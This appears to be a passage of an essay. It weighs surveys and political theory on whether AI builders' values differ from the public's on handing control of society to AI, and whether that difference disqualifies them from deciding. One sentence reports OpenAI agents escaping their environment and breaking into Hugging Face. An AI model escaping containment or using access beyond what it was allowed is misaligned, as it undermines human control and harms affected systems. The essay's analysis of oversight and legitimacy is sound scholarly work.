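The best survey of technology founders predates the present AI industry. In 2017 David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra asked more than 600 founders and chief executives of American technology companies about politics, and compared their answers with those of campaign donors and ordinary citizens. They reported in 2019 that the founders were liberal on redistribution, social issues and openness to the rest of the world but conservative on government regulation of business, a combination that few other wealthy Americans shared.

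The study concerned ordinary economic and social policy, and founders' politics may have shifted since. Musk, for example, backed Donald Trump in 2024. The study is still useful as history because it shows that a group's views can be close to those of a large part of the public on one subject and far from them on another. Regulation is the most relevant subject here, since people who want government to stay out of business may want it to stay out of AI too. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey among the founders of AI companies, and with only seven at Anthropic, for example, there are too few of them for ordinary polling.

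### General outlook on AI

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) draws on two surveys from 2024. The first, in August, covered 5,410 American adults from a randomly recruited panel. The second covered 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom Pew found among the authors and speakers at AI conferences. Pew notes that the expert results represent only those who replied, because there is no complete list of AI experts to sample from.

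AI experts were much more optimistic about AI than the American public. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Pew also asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. eWeek reports that 47 per cent of experts were more excited and 15 per cent more concerned, while 11 per cent of the public were more excited and 51 per cent more concerned. Americans do not seem to have warmed to AI since then. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens about AI's effect over the next ten years, and again 17 per cent expected a positive effect, while 42 per cent expected a negative one.

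These figures measure expectations, and people with the same values can expect different things. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that AI will take people's jobs, including his own. An AI researcher might value steady work as much as he does but be more hopeful about AI because her own job looks safe. About three quarters of the experts in Pew's survey thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with about a quarter of the public. If both groups were right about themselves, much of the gap could exist even if they agreed on what matters in life.

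*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, run from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a preprint site since 2020. In June and July 2024, about 7.6 per cent began the survey and 5.3 per cent finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 of the replies. Since 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the survey is mainly evidence about academic researchers.

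The team reused questions that others had asked the British public in 2023. Nine per cent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public. The comparison is rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered a year later, but British researchers' answers did not differ much from those of the other researchers.

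The two groups' views on harm were much closer. Given a list of possible harms, both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers.

Many AI scientists who see great benefits in AI also see great risks. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 study in which Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw. About 41 per cent of the scientists saw a great deal of both, compared with 21 per cent of the public. About 21 per cent of the scientists were simply positive, far more than the public's 4 per cent but still a minority.

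The London survey also included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who answered, 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 1 per cent named a loss of human agency. The team concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. The question allowed only one worry, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion, because a researcher who feared extinction but feared criminals slightly more would not appear among the 3.4 per cent. The total also depends on how one sorts the answers. Adding those about keeping AI under control and about a lack of human oversight could bring it to about 10 per cent, roughly the same as malicious use, the largest single category.

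Researchers who thought in the summer of 2024 that talk of uncontrolled AI was hype may also have reconsidered since then. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its development.

### Consciousness and creativity

People who think a machine could have experiences of its own have one less reason to object to machines replacing us. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) addresses this issue more directly than most studies. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked the same questions of 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and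 feels pleasure or pain.

The two groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave such systems a 25 per cent chance of existing by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100, while the public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. The public was more inclined to think they would never exist.

The results on moral questions support the argument from unrepresentativeness less than one might expect. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for the systems' own sake, and they did not differ significantly. Neither group much liked the idea of giving them political rights such as the vote. Some 49 per cent of the public, but only 35 per cent of researchers, would grant such systems "computing rights", which covered maintenance, access to energy and self-development. This gap counts against the idea that these researchers have a special sympathy for machines.

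The groups differed more over whether to restrict AI with subjective experience. Among the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build it, compared with 17 per cent of researchers. Two thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, while researchers were evenly split. Two thirds of researchers opposed an outright ban, but the public was divided. Each person saw only half of these statements, so these figures come from smaller samples than the survey totals. Fifty-nine per cent of the public thought a conscious AI would be more dangerous to humanity than one without experiences, compared with 46 per cent of researchers.

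The researchers and the public placed about the same value on machine minds but disagreed about how tightly to restrict developers. Broockman and his colleagues found a similar pattern among founders, though they asked different questions. These answers don't show whether the researchers or the public would accept conscious machines as rulers or successors.

A smaller study looks more closely at what people think machines are capable of. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 practitioners with 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe, recruited in 2025 through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people swap survey responses. Because this is a convenience sample that combines academics with company staff, its percentages can't be generalized to practitioners or the public as a whole.

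Some of its gaps are still large. Among the public, 74 per cent strongly believed that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32 per cent of practitioners. Part of this gap is probably a disagreement about what "creative" means, since practitioners may apply the word to any new combination of ideas. But someone who thinks that only humans can create will expect a world of machines to have no real new music or novels, and so will see the replacement of humans as a greater loss.

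Loakman and Lin also asked whether companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent. 4 per cent of the public said yes, compared with 31 per cent of practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data helps their careers. If so, a difference in values can come partly from a conflict of interest, and the two arguments against builders would be less independent in practice than in logic.

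But the London survey, which had more than fifty times as many researchers, suggests the opposite. In that survey, 47 per cent of university researchers and 43 per cent of industry researchers wanted companies to get explicit permission from creators, compared with 37 per cent of the British public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", and the survey offered intermediate options such as letting creators opt out. Two surveys can therefore give conflicting results about which group is stricter even on copyright, a far more familiar issue than whether AI should succeed humanity.

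### Who works in AI

Some critics focus on the demographics of AI builders rather than their opinions. In the London survey, 81 per cent of respondents were men and 18 per cent were women, and 71 per cent had a doctorate, compared with about 2 per cent of American adults. Interface, a European think tank, examined about 1.6 million AI professionals in 2024 and found that women made up 22 per cent of them worldwide and less than 14 per cent of senior executives.

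Nationality is harder to measure. A quarter of the London respondents worked in the United States, 11 per cent in Britain and 8 per cent in China. Seventeen per cent worked in low- or middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. The survey was only in English, so it probably understates China's share. People also don't always work in the country they come from. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied leading researchers with papers accepted at a major conference in 2022. Of those at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

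All these figures describe the AI field in general, rather than the staff of the few companies that could bring about a succession. They are also only indirect evidence about values, because people of the same sex, country or education disagree about most things. In the London survey, for example, 8 per cent of women and 4 per cent of men named bias as their main worry about AI, so more than nine in ten of both sexes named something else.

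Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, one of the widest gaps of this kind between the sexes. Overall, 56 per cent of the experts expected this, compared with 17 per cent of the public. If half of the experts had been women, and the additional women had answered like those surveyed, the experts' figure would have been about 50 per cent. By this rough estimate, the shortage of women would explain six or seven points of the 39-point gap between the experts and the public.

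The rest of the difference must come from something that demographic targets do not address, probably including the choice to work on AI. A company could match the world's population exactly by sex, nationality and schooling and still consist entirely of people who chose to make a career of building AI. Recruiting more widely may be fair for other reasons, but it would not guarantee a staff that shared the public's hopes for the future.

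### What the public thinks of being governed by AI

In November 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research conducted the most direct poll on handover, asking a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that the AI companies themselves describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, says the respondents were turning down AI "gone right": 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Respondents also opposed legal rights for AI (72 per cent) and a world without work (65 per cent, with 20 per cent in favour).

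These descriptions are Teslo's paraphrases of the pollster's questions, and she opposes handover. The exact wording matters because the answers don't fit together perfectly. If 68 per cent wanted humans to make every major decision and only 59 per cent rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, at least 9 per cent wanted humans to make those decisions but didn't reject such a world. They may have been unsure, or they may have taken "run" to mean operating services such as trains. People have had little reason to form settled opinions on this, so small changes in wording can change the result.

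Critics have accused Blue Rose of exploiting that. In an earlier survey, the firm asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people if it overtook them in intelligence. According to the slides of Blue Rose Research (2026), 17 per cent thought it would mostly help and 69 per cent thought it would mostly harm. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually opposes new regulation of technology, objected that the firm had led with a "science-fiction hypothetical". It pointed to a more balanced result, in which 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 per cent were pessimistic. But the slides also include a question about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, on which 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent were pessimistic.

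ITIF's strongest complaint, about a groundless job-loss claim in a test advertisement, does not affect the question on superintelligence. And asking people what they think of succession before it happens requires a hypothetical question.

Polls by other organizations, with other sponsors, also find that Americans want people to stay in control of AI. Ortutay and Sanders report an Associated Press poll from October 2026 in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, but most still preferred humans to make decisions with serious consequences. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* put support for a guaranteed off switch at 86 per cent in June 2026,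 but this is weak evidence because the institute campaigns for regulation and few people would oppose an off switch for any technology.

In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 23 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24 per cent of adults had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74 per cent had little or none.

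The one large exception to this pattern is a poll by the Heartland Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 in the autumn of 2025. Forty-one per cent, including more than half of the conservatives, supported a proposal to let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions. The proposal would take this power away from most human lawmakers; 21 per cent supported it strongly and 49 per cent opposed it (Rasmussen Reports, *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power*, 2025).

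Heartland called its result "shocking", which suggests that it hoped to alarm people. The poll also excluded everyone over 39. Still, two in five is a lot of support for a proposal to sideline most elected lawmakers. Some supporters may have been expressing contempt for politicians more than faith in machines, and may have assumed that voters could reverse the arrangement. On that assumption, the proposal is not quite a handover, because a handover has to be lasting.

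Pollsters have asked much less about replacement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, asked Americans to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI, and the highest-rated included human extinction and replacement. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers show that people fear extinction, but not what they would think of the future some successionists imagine, in which humans dwindle peacefully and wise machines carry on. Most would probably dislike it, but that is a guess.

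### Beyond the United States

Americans are about 4 per cent of the people a worldwide succession would affect, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some national parliamentarians with an AI that had access to citizens' data. In Europe as a whole 51 per cent supported the idea, though 69 per cent of British respondents opposed it. In China 75 per cent supported it, while in the United States 60 per cent opposed it.

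That poll is old, and its respondents had never used a chatbot like Claude. An AI that fills some seats in a parliament also has less power than one that runs a country. But the spread between countries is wider than most of the gaps between researchers and the public within one country. If that spread has lasted, a builder in San Francisco who supports handover could be unrepresentative of Americans but fairly typical of humanity, which American polls would not show.

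More recent surveys abroad are mostly about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects and that one in five expects it to cause civil unrest.

### How many builders support succession

The only figure in circulation is Teslo's informal estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies support some version of handover to AI, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the companies. The estimate rests on thin evidence, and its terms are vague. "AI safety community" has no clear boundary, and "some version" could cover both the man who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome and someone who strongly wants it.

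Even if the estimate were exactly right, it could not show that builders are unusual without a matching figure for the public. A slightly higher share of young American voters, 41 per cent, would let an AI control most public policy, but that figure concerns a different proposal, so the comparison does not show which group is more willing to hand control to AI.

Nobody seems to have estimated, even informally, what percentage of people in AI favor AI replacing humanity. The closest thing to an estimate is Teslo's impression that successionism is uncommon and that most want humanity to survive. Public statements by individual successionists show that the belief exists in AI circles, but not how widespread it is, because people with startling opinions get invited to give talks.

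Some staff suspect that they are out of touch. Teslo quotes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. He agreed that people should be angry with him and other developers, but added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." His admission is unusually direct, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues agree.

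The best evidence about what company staff want points towards caution. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. But the signatories were self-selected, and Anthropic alone has about 5,300 staff, so we can't infer the typical employee's view from the statement. Signing also committed no one to slowing down, only to making a slowdown possible. Someone who supports handing control to AI could sign it to gain time to make sure that the AI in charge is a good one.

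### Where researchers side with the public against the companies

People with technical knowledge of AI do not all share one view that sets them apart from an anxious public. In the London survey, a majority of researchers thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Only one in four thought that companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google had both urged the American government to protect that freedom.

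Pew also found that more than half of both the experts and the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and worried that government regulation would not go far enough. Where experts work seems to matter. About six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten of those at private companies. In the London survey, researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Having a stake in the industry could make people less worried, or worried people could be less likely to work in it.

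AI researchers and the public may now hold fairly similar views on the pace of AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports an autumn survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. At face value, both groups favour restraint, the public by a wider margin. But "AI researchers" can mean anyone from a doctoral student to a company's chief scientist, and the survey figure combines two very different policies, slowing and stopping.

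Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives pollsters offer. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, almost twice Quinnipiac's 30 per cent. A CBS News poll in September likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. People who want to slow AI down may choose stopping if the only other option is carrying on.

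Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Researchers and companies disagree more clearly about data ownership, responsibility for harm, and who sets the agenda.

The researchers' sympathy with the public also has limits. According to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the London survey, researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main choices about the technology have been made. Researchers in every sector tended to think that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. When the team asked what worried them most, about one in a thousand mentioned the lack of public involvement in governing AI. Many academic researchers would object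 to a company deciding by itself whether AI succeeds humanity, but some might prefer a committee of computer scientists to a public vote.

### What a survey of succession would have to ask

The surveys show that researchers expect more good from AI than the public does and are less willing to see governments restrain its development. No published survey seems to have asked both groups the same question about AI succeeding humanity, so the surveys don't establish that builders are more willing than other people to let AI govern or replace humanity. Dreksler and colleagues came closest, and they found little difference between the groups' views on the moral standing of machines.

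A better survey would ask about handover and replacement separately, and would ask what people want instead of what they expect. The handover question might read, "Suppose an AI system had proved wise and kind over many years. Should it have the final say over your country's laws, if people could never take that power back?" The replacement question might read, "Suppose humans died out peacefully over several centuries, and AI systems with lives as rich as ours carried on. How good or bad would that be?" Both should offer "don't know" as an answer. A random half of respondents could get a version of the handover question in which people could take the power back. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the apparent support for handover depends on being able to reverse it.

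A pollster would have to ask all four groups identically worded questions, in several languages, and count company staff separately from academic researchers. With 400 replies from each of two groups, the pollster could measure the difference between them to within about seven percentage points. That would be enough to detect a gap as large as most of those in Dreksler's study, but not a small one.

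Getting honest replies from company staff would be harder than getting enough replies. An independent university would need the companies' agreement to draw names at random from complete staff lists and keep the answers secret from employers. A low response rate could badly distort the result. If 20 per cent of a company's staff supported handover, and supporters were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the survey would report 33 per cent. The seven founders are too few to be anonymous, so they would have to answer publicly, with a strong incentive to say what their customers and regulators wanted to hear.

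## When a difference in values takes away the authority to decide

If such a survey found that AI builders favour handover far more often than other people do, it would establish the first premise of the argument from unrepresentativeness. The argument also needs the principle that a group with such different values may not decide for everyone else. Without qualification, that principle would also disqualify most judges, surgeons and legislators.

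### The missing premise

A surgeon may think that a short active life is better than a long one spent in bed, while most of her patients think the opposite. This does no harm as long as she asks them what they want before she operates, because the patient then makes the choice that depends on values and the surgeon only decides how to carry it out. If she acted on her own view instead, her patients would have a grievance even if she operated skillfully.

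A judge can't let the prisoner choose the sentence, but the judge applies laws that other people made, a higher court can overturn the ruling, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law. Legislators come closest to a counterexample, since they make choices about values for people who may hate the outcome. Still, voters elect them and can remove them.

In all these cases, people who don't share the decider's values can refuse the decision, correct it or remove the decider. The argument about AI builders therefore needs the narrower premise that a group may not settle a question of values for other people if its values on that question differ systematically from theirs and they can do none of these things.

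If nobody gave builders this authority and nobody can remove them, that seems objection enough, whatever they believe. A difference in values adds to the objection by taking away the one defence left to people who act without authority, which is that they did what the others would have done. A neighbour who lets a plumber into your house to fix a burst pipe while you are abroad can offer this defence, but one who has your kitchen repainted in his favourite colour can't. Builders could at least try it if their values matched everyone else's.

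### Resembling people and acting for them

Political theorists have long argued over whether representatives need to be like the people they represent. Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation* framed the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she distinguished descriptive representation, in which representatives resemble the represented, from substantive representation, in which they act on their behalf and in their interests. Either can exist without the other, as when a lawyer serves a client she doesn't resemble.

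Pitkin gives the example of attending a financial conference in place of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would have panicked and probably made the wrong decision, but she surely has no duty to do the same on his behalf. In legislatures, too, resembling a group doesn't guarantee that a legislator will try to act for it. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, describes research from the 1970s on New Hampshire, which then had more women legislators than any other American state, and most of those women did not see themselves as acting for women.

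So a builder could say that she can serve the public's interests without sharing its values. But Jones and his agent presumably agree about what he wants from a financial conference, and there is no such agreement about handover. Suppose the builder says that a wise AI would end war and cure most diseases, and that this is good for people whether or not they want machines to govern them. She has then used her own values to rank peace and health above self-government. Many people may agree with that ranking, but it is what the dispute is about. Pitkin offers little help, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy she never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests, and in the end recommended judging representatives by the reasons they give for going against people's wishes.

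Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of representatives who follow their own judgement when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that they had chosen a member of Parliament, not a member of Bristol. He then supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many of them disliked, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there because he was going to lose. Builders who offer to act as humanity's trustees want the same freedom to follow their own judgement, but without the risk of being voted out.

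### When likeness matters most

Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, answered the question in her title with "a contingent 'yes'". She accepted Pitkin's view that representatives should mainly serve people's interests, and asked when it helps for representatives to be like the people they represent. Two of her answers are relevant to AI.

The first concerns what she called uncrystallised interests, on issues so new that parties and candidates have taken no position. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun was the only Black member of the U.S. Senate. A colleague amended a bill to renew a design patent for a badge that featured the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun noticed the amendment, objected and persuaded enough senators to change their votes. She had almost certainly never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so her voters could not have chosen her for her position on it, but they had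 chosen someone likely to react as they would.

Handover is uncrystallised in this sense. Its designers would face dozens of questions that nobody had told them how to answer, such as whether the AI could overrule a referendum, or let a small language die out if teaching it was a waste of money. They would have to rely on their own reactions. If builders' reactions differ from other people's, the differences could accumulate without anyone intending it.

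Mansbridge's other context is distrust. Around 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, an ally of the Equal Rights Amendment campaign, suggested wording modelled on an existing part of the Constitution. The campaigners distrusted him, partly because a young aide of his had reportedly called them "hysterical", and they rejected the wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks it would have removed an uncertainty that later helped to defeat the amendment. People may therefore reject good advice because they distrust the person giving it, which matters if three quarters of American adults have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) named class as a growing source of such distrust, since fewer legislators now come from working-class backgrounds.

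Her argument applies only partly here. She was writing about groups with a history of subordination, and software engineers have no history of subordinating the public. But unforeseen questions and failed communication can cause problems even without that history.

She also answered the common objection that if likeness matters, left-handed people and redheads will want seats too. She replied that left-handers do belong in a discussion about designing surgical instruments. A trait counts when it brings a relevant perspective or an interest that conflicts with other people's. This gives a principled reason to limit the argument about builders to values that bear on succession. In theory, one left-hander is enough to alert the others to a problem with the instruments, but when people settle a conflict by voting, the numbers on each side matter.

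### A panel of nine

Suppose 40 per cent of AI builders and 15 per cent of the public favour handover. These are invented figures, since nobody has measured the real ones. Nine people, drawn at random from one group, vote without influencing one another, and five votes are enough to approve a handover. If *p* is the share of the group in favour, the chance of approval is

$$P = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{9-k}$$

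where $\binom{9}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. There are 126 ways to pick five, so the chance that exactly five of nine builders are in favour is 126 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁴, or about 17 per cent. Adding the chances of six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 27 per cent. The same sum for the public gives about 0.6 per cent. Support among builders is less than three times as high as among the public, but a panel of builders is about 47 times as likely to approve.

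A panel of builders would probably be less representative of builders as a whole than a random selection, because people who care about a subject are more likely to volunteer to decide it. If 40 per cent of builders support handover and supporters are twice as likely as their colleagues to volunteer, they make up 57 per cent of the volunteers, and a panel drawn from that group will probably approve handover. Including people who are not builders makes approval less likely.

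| Panel of nine | Chance of a majority for handover |
|---|---|
| Public, drawn at random | 0.6% |
| Public, supporters twice as likely to volunteer | 6% |
| Three builders and six members of the public | 3% |
| Five builders and four members of the public | 8% |
| Builders, drawn at random | 27% |
| Builders, supporters twice as likely to volunteer | 67% |

A bigger panel would reduce the effect of chance but not that of self-selection. With 101 randomly chosen builders, the probability of approval falls to about 2 per cent, because most builders are opposed and a large sample will usually reflect that. With 101 volunteers, it rises to about 93 per cent. A company could hold a large, honest vote among the staff who wanted to take part and still get a result that most of its staff, and even more of the public, oppose.

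The model leaves out discussion among panel members. Three builders who knew the subject well could sway six people who did not, so mixing the membership may narrow the difference less than it does in the table.

### Differences nobody has measured

A selected group can differ from the public in ways that no survey has recorded. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund used this point against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund granted that education helps people rule wisely, but argued that educated people may also be more likely to have some other trait that does more harm than their education does good. He called this the demographic objection.

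Mill's defenders could propose giving the extra votes only to a sample of the educated that matches the population by race, class and sex. Estlund imagines a doubter who suspects that the sample still contains too many racists, a suspicion that would be hard to test. Another doubter names no particular trait but suspects that the sample still has one that distorts its decisions. In his example, the educated turn out to be unusually sexually frustrated and govern like puritans. Estlund thinks such suspicions are reasonable enough to block the scheme, because he holds that political authority needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject.

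That standard is demanding, and without it a suspicion that nobody can specify proves little. Estlund says similar doubts also defeat any defence of equal votes that relies on some group's special insight. But the case of AI builders involves less guesswork, because even a demographically representative group of them would consist of people who chose to build AI.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher sympathetic to giving informed voters more power, answers that democracies fail the same test. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he points out that richer, employed and middle-aged people vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory, so if an unrepresentative electorate is unjust, real elections are unjust too. Brennan is right about turnout, and it would be unfair to expect builders to resemble the public more closely than any parliament does. But his argument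 does not help them much, because he ranks eight systems by how far they avoid favouring advantaged voters and puts restricted suffrage last. Letting only the staff of an AI company decide would be among the most restricted forms of suffrage possible.

Sean Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), generalised Estlund's point so that it no longer depends on prejudice or selfishness. They use the analogy of statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may have more heart disease than people who don't, even if the drug helps every one of them, because those at high risk are the ones who take it. Similarly, whatever leads people to acquire a qualification may also affect how they vote. If people mostly learn about politics to win arguments for their own side, a test of political knowledge will select partisans. Choosing people who work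 in AI will likewise select enthusiasts if most of them went into the field because the idea of AI thrills them.

Ingham and Wiens also explain why nobody minds that the engineers who choose between two bridge designs are an unusual group. Engineers may differ from the public in class and politics, but those differences don't affect which design they would pick. Enthusiasm for AI, however, could easily affect whether someone wants AI to govern. Ingham and Wiens conclude only that there is no reason to expect a select group to choose better, not that it would choose worse.

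### Minorities who turn out to be right

Nine of the twelve men who founded London's committee against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers, a small sect that many of their neighbours thought peculiar. They were unrepresentative but right about the slave trade. A believer in handover could see herself in the same position, especially if she thinks machines may have minds whose interests everybody else ignores.

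But the committee did not claim the authority to decide. It gathered evidence, organised petitions and lobbied until Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Unrepresentative builders can likewise argue freely for handover, since they would be barred only from making the final decision. The Quakers were also less unrepresentative than they look. British law on the slave trade bound enslaved people, who had no say in it, as well as British voters. If everyone bound by that law had been able to vote on it, the Quakers would have been much closer to the average view than Parliament was.

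People who suffer a grave wrong, or who rescue others from one, can be justified in acting without anyone's authority. Few would now say that the enslaved people who revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 needed permission. If companies were mistreating conscious machines, that might justify an employee in stopping the mistreatment, but it would not justify her in giving machines permanent power over billions of people who had nothing to do with it.

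### A public that has not thought about it

Most people have probably thought very little about handing over to AI, so a gap between their views and those of builders might come from ignorance instead of values. Researchers can check this in two ways.

One way to test whether the gap between builders and the public on handover comes from ignorance or values is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them question experts and argue in small groups, and then survey them again. In a British poll on crime in 1994, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. For handover, organisers would put a sample of builders through the same process. If public support rose from 15 to 35 per cent while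 builders stayed at 40, ignorance probably explained most of the gap. If neither group moved, the gap probably reflects a difference in values. Builders might move too, since some of them may never have discussed the subject with anyone who dreads it. The briefing papers are a weakness of this method. Ingham and Wiens warn that organisers' biases can creep into such material, and many of the obvious people to write about AI work for AI companies.

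The other method estimates "enlightened preferences" statistically. Researchers ask people about their opinions and backgrounds and give them a factual quiz. They compare well-informed and badly informed people who are otherwise alike, and calculate what the public would want if everyone had full marks and nothing else about them changed. Suppose this raised the public's estimated support for handover from 15 to 23 per cent. Information would then account for 8 points of the 25-point gap between the public and builders, leaving 17 unexplained by it.

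Ingham and Wiens point out that such an estimate can correct only for traits that the researchers recorded. If people read about AI because they already like it, part of those 8 points reflects their prior enthusiasm rather than their knowledge, and the real difference in values is larger than 17 points. Nobody seems to have applied either method to views on handover, so we don't know how much of any gap would remain after accounting for knowledge. If most of it disappeared, the argument from unrepresentativeness would be much weaker. Even then, the public's ignorance would be a reason to inform people before asking them, rather than a good reason not to ask them.

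### Majorities that do wrong

Representative values do not by themselves confer the authority to decide, even if unrepresentative values can take it away. A panel that mirrored the public perfectly could hand power to an AI that enforced the majority's religion, and everyone else would rightly object that the panel lacked the authority to do so. Mansbridge writes that representation in proportion to numbers is not enough for legitimacy, which also requires strong protection for minority rights and either shared power or cross-cutting interests, so that the same people do not lose every time. After a permanent handover, a minority that lost the first vote could not form a new alliance and win the next one.

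Sharing the public's values is therefore not enough to give someone the authority to decide. This does not weaken the case against the builders, because that case does not depend on the majority having a right to do whatever it wants.

### Where the argument holds

Unrepresentative values are a strong reason to bar people from making a decision when it depends on values, binds everyone and cannot be reversed, and when the people making it cannot be removed. The reason is weaker when fewer of these conditions hold.

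Many decisions about AI involve both questions of fact, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer, and questions of value, such as whether people should give up some self-government for more safety. Builders' unusual values disqualify them only from settling the questions of value. On questions of fact, the values of the people who test the system matter only if they distort the answer. A couple who let an AI manage their savings are also making a choice about values, but it binds only them, so their neighbours' opinion of it doesn't matter.

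The nine-member panels show why it matters whether a decision can be reversed. Suppose a new panel votes every year and a single yes is final. Panels of randomly chosen builders would have about a 95 per cent chance of approving handover within ten years, even though most builders oppose it. Panels drawn from the public would have about a 25 per cent chance within fifty years, even if 85 per cent of the public stayed opposed. If a later panel could undo the decision, an approval from an unlucky draw would usually last only a year.

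The U.S. Supreme Court meets most of the conditions. Its judges serve for life and settle questions of value for the whole country, and Americans complain that the judges are unlike them. But the Court's decisions can be undone. It declared a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022. People who objected to the first ruling waited 49 years, but they could at least work for a different result.

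The power to remove people from office matters partly because it influences them even before anyone uses it. Finlay Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that a government has to consider the interests of everyone who can vote, or risk losing power. The political theorist Samuel Bagg defends elections and universal suffrage by arguing that they make it harder for an elite to entrench itself, without claiming that ordinary voters judge well. The public can't vote out AI builders, and founders often control the shareholder votes in their companies. If the builders gave an AI lasting authority, removing them would become less likely and also less useful, because it would no longer change who governed.

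## The objection that everyone is an interested party

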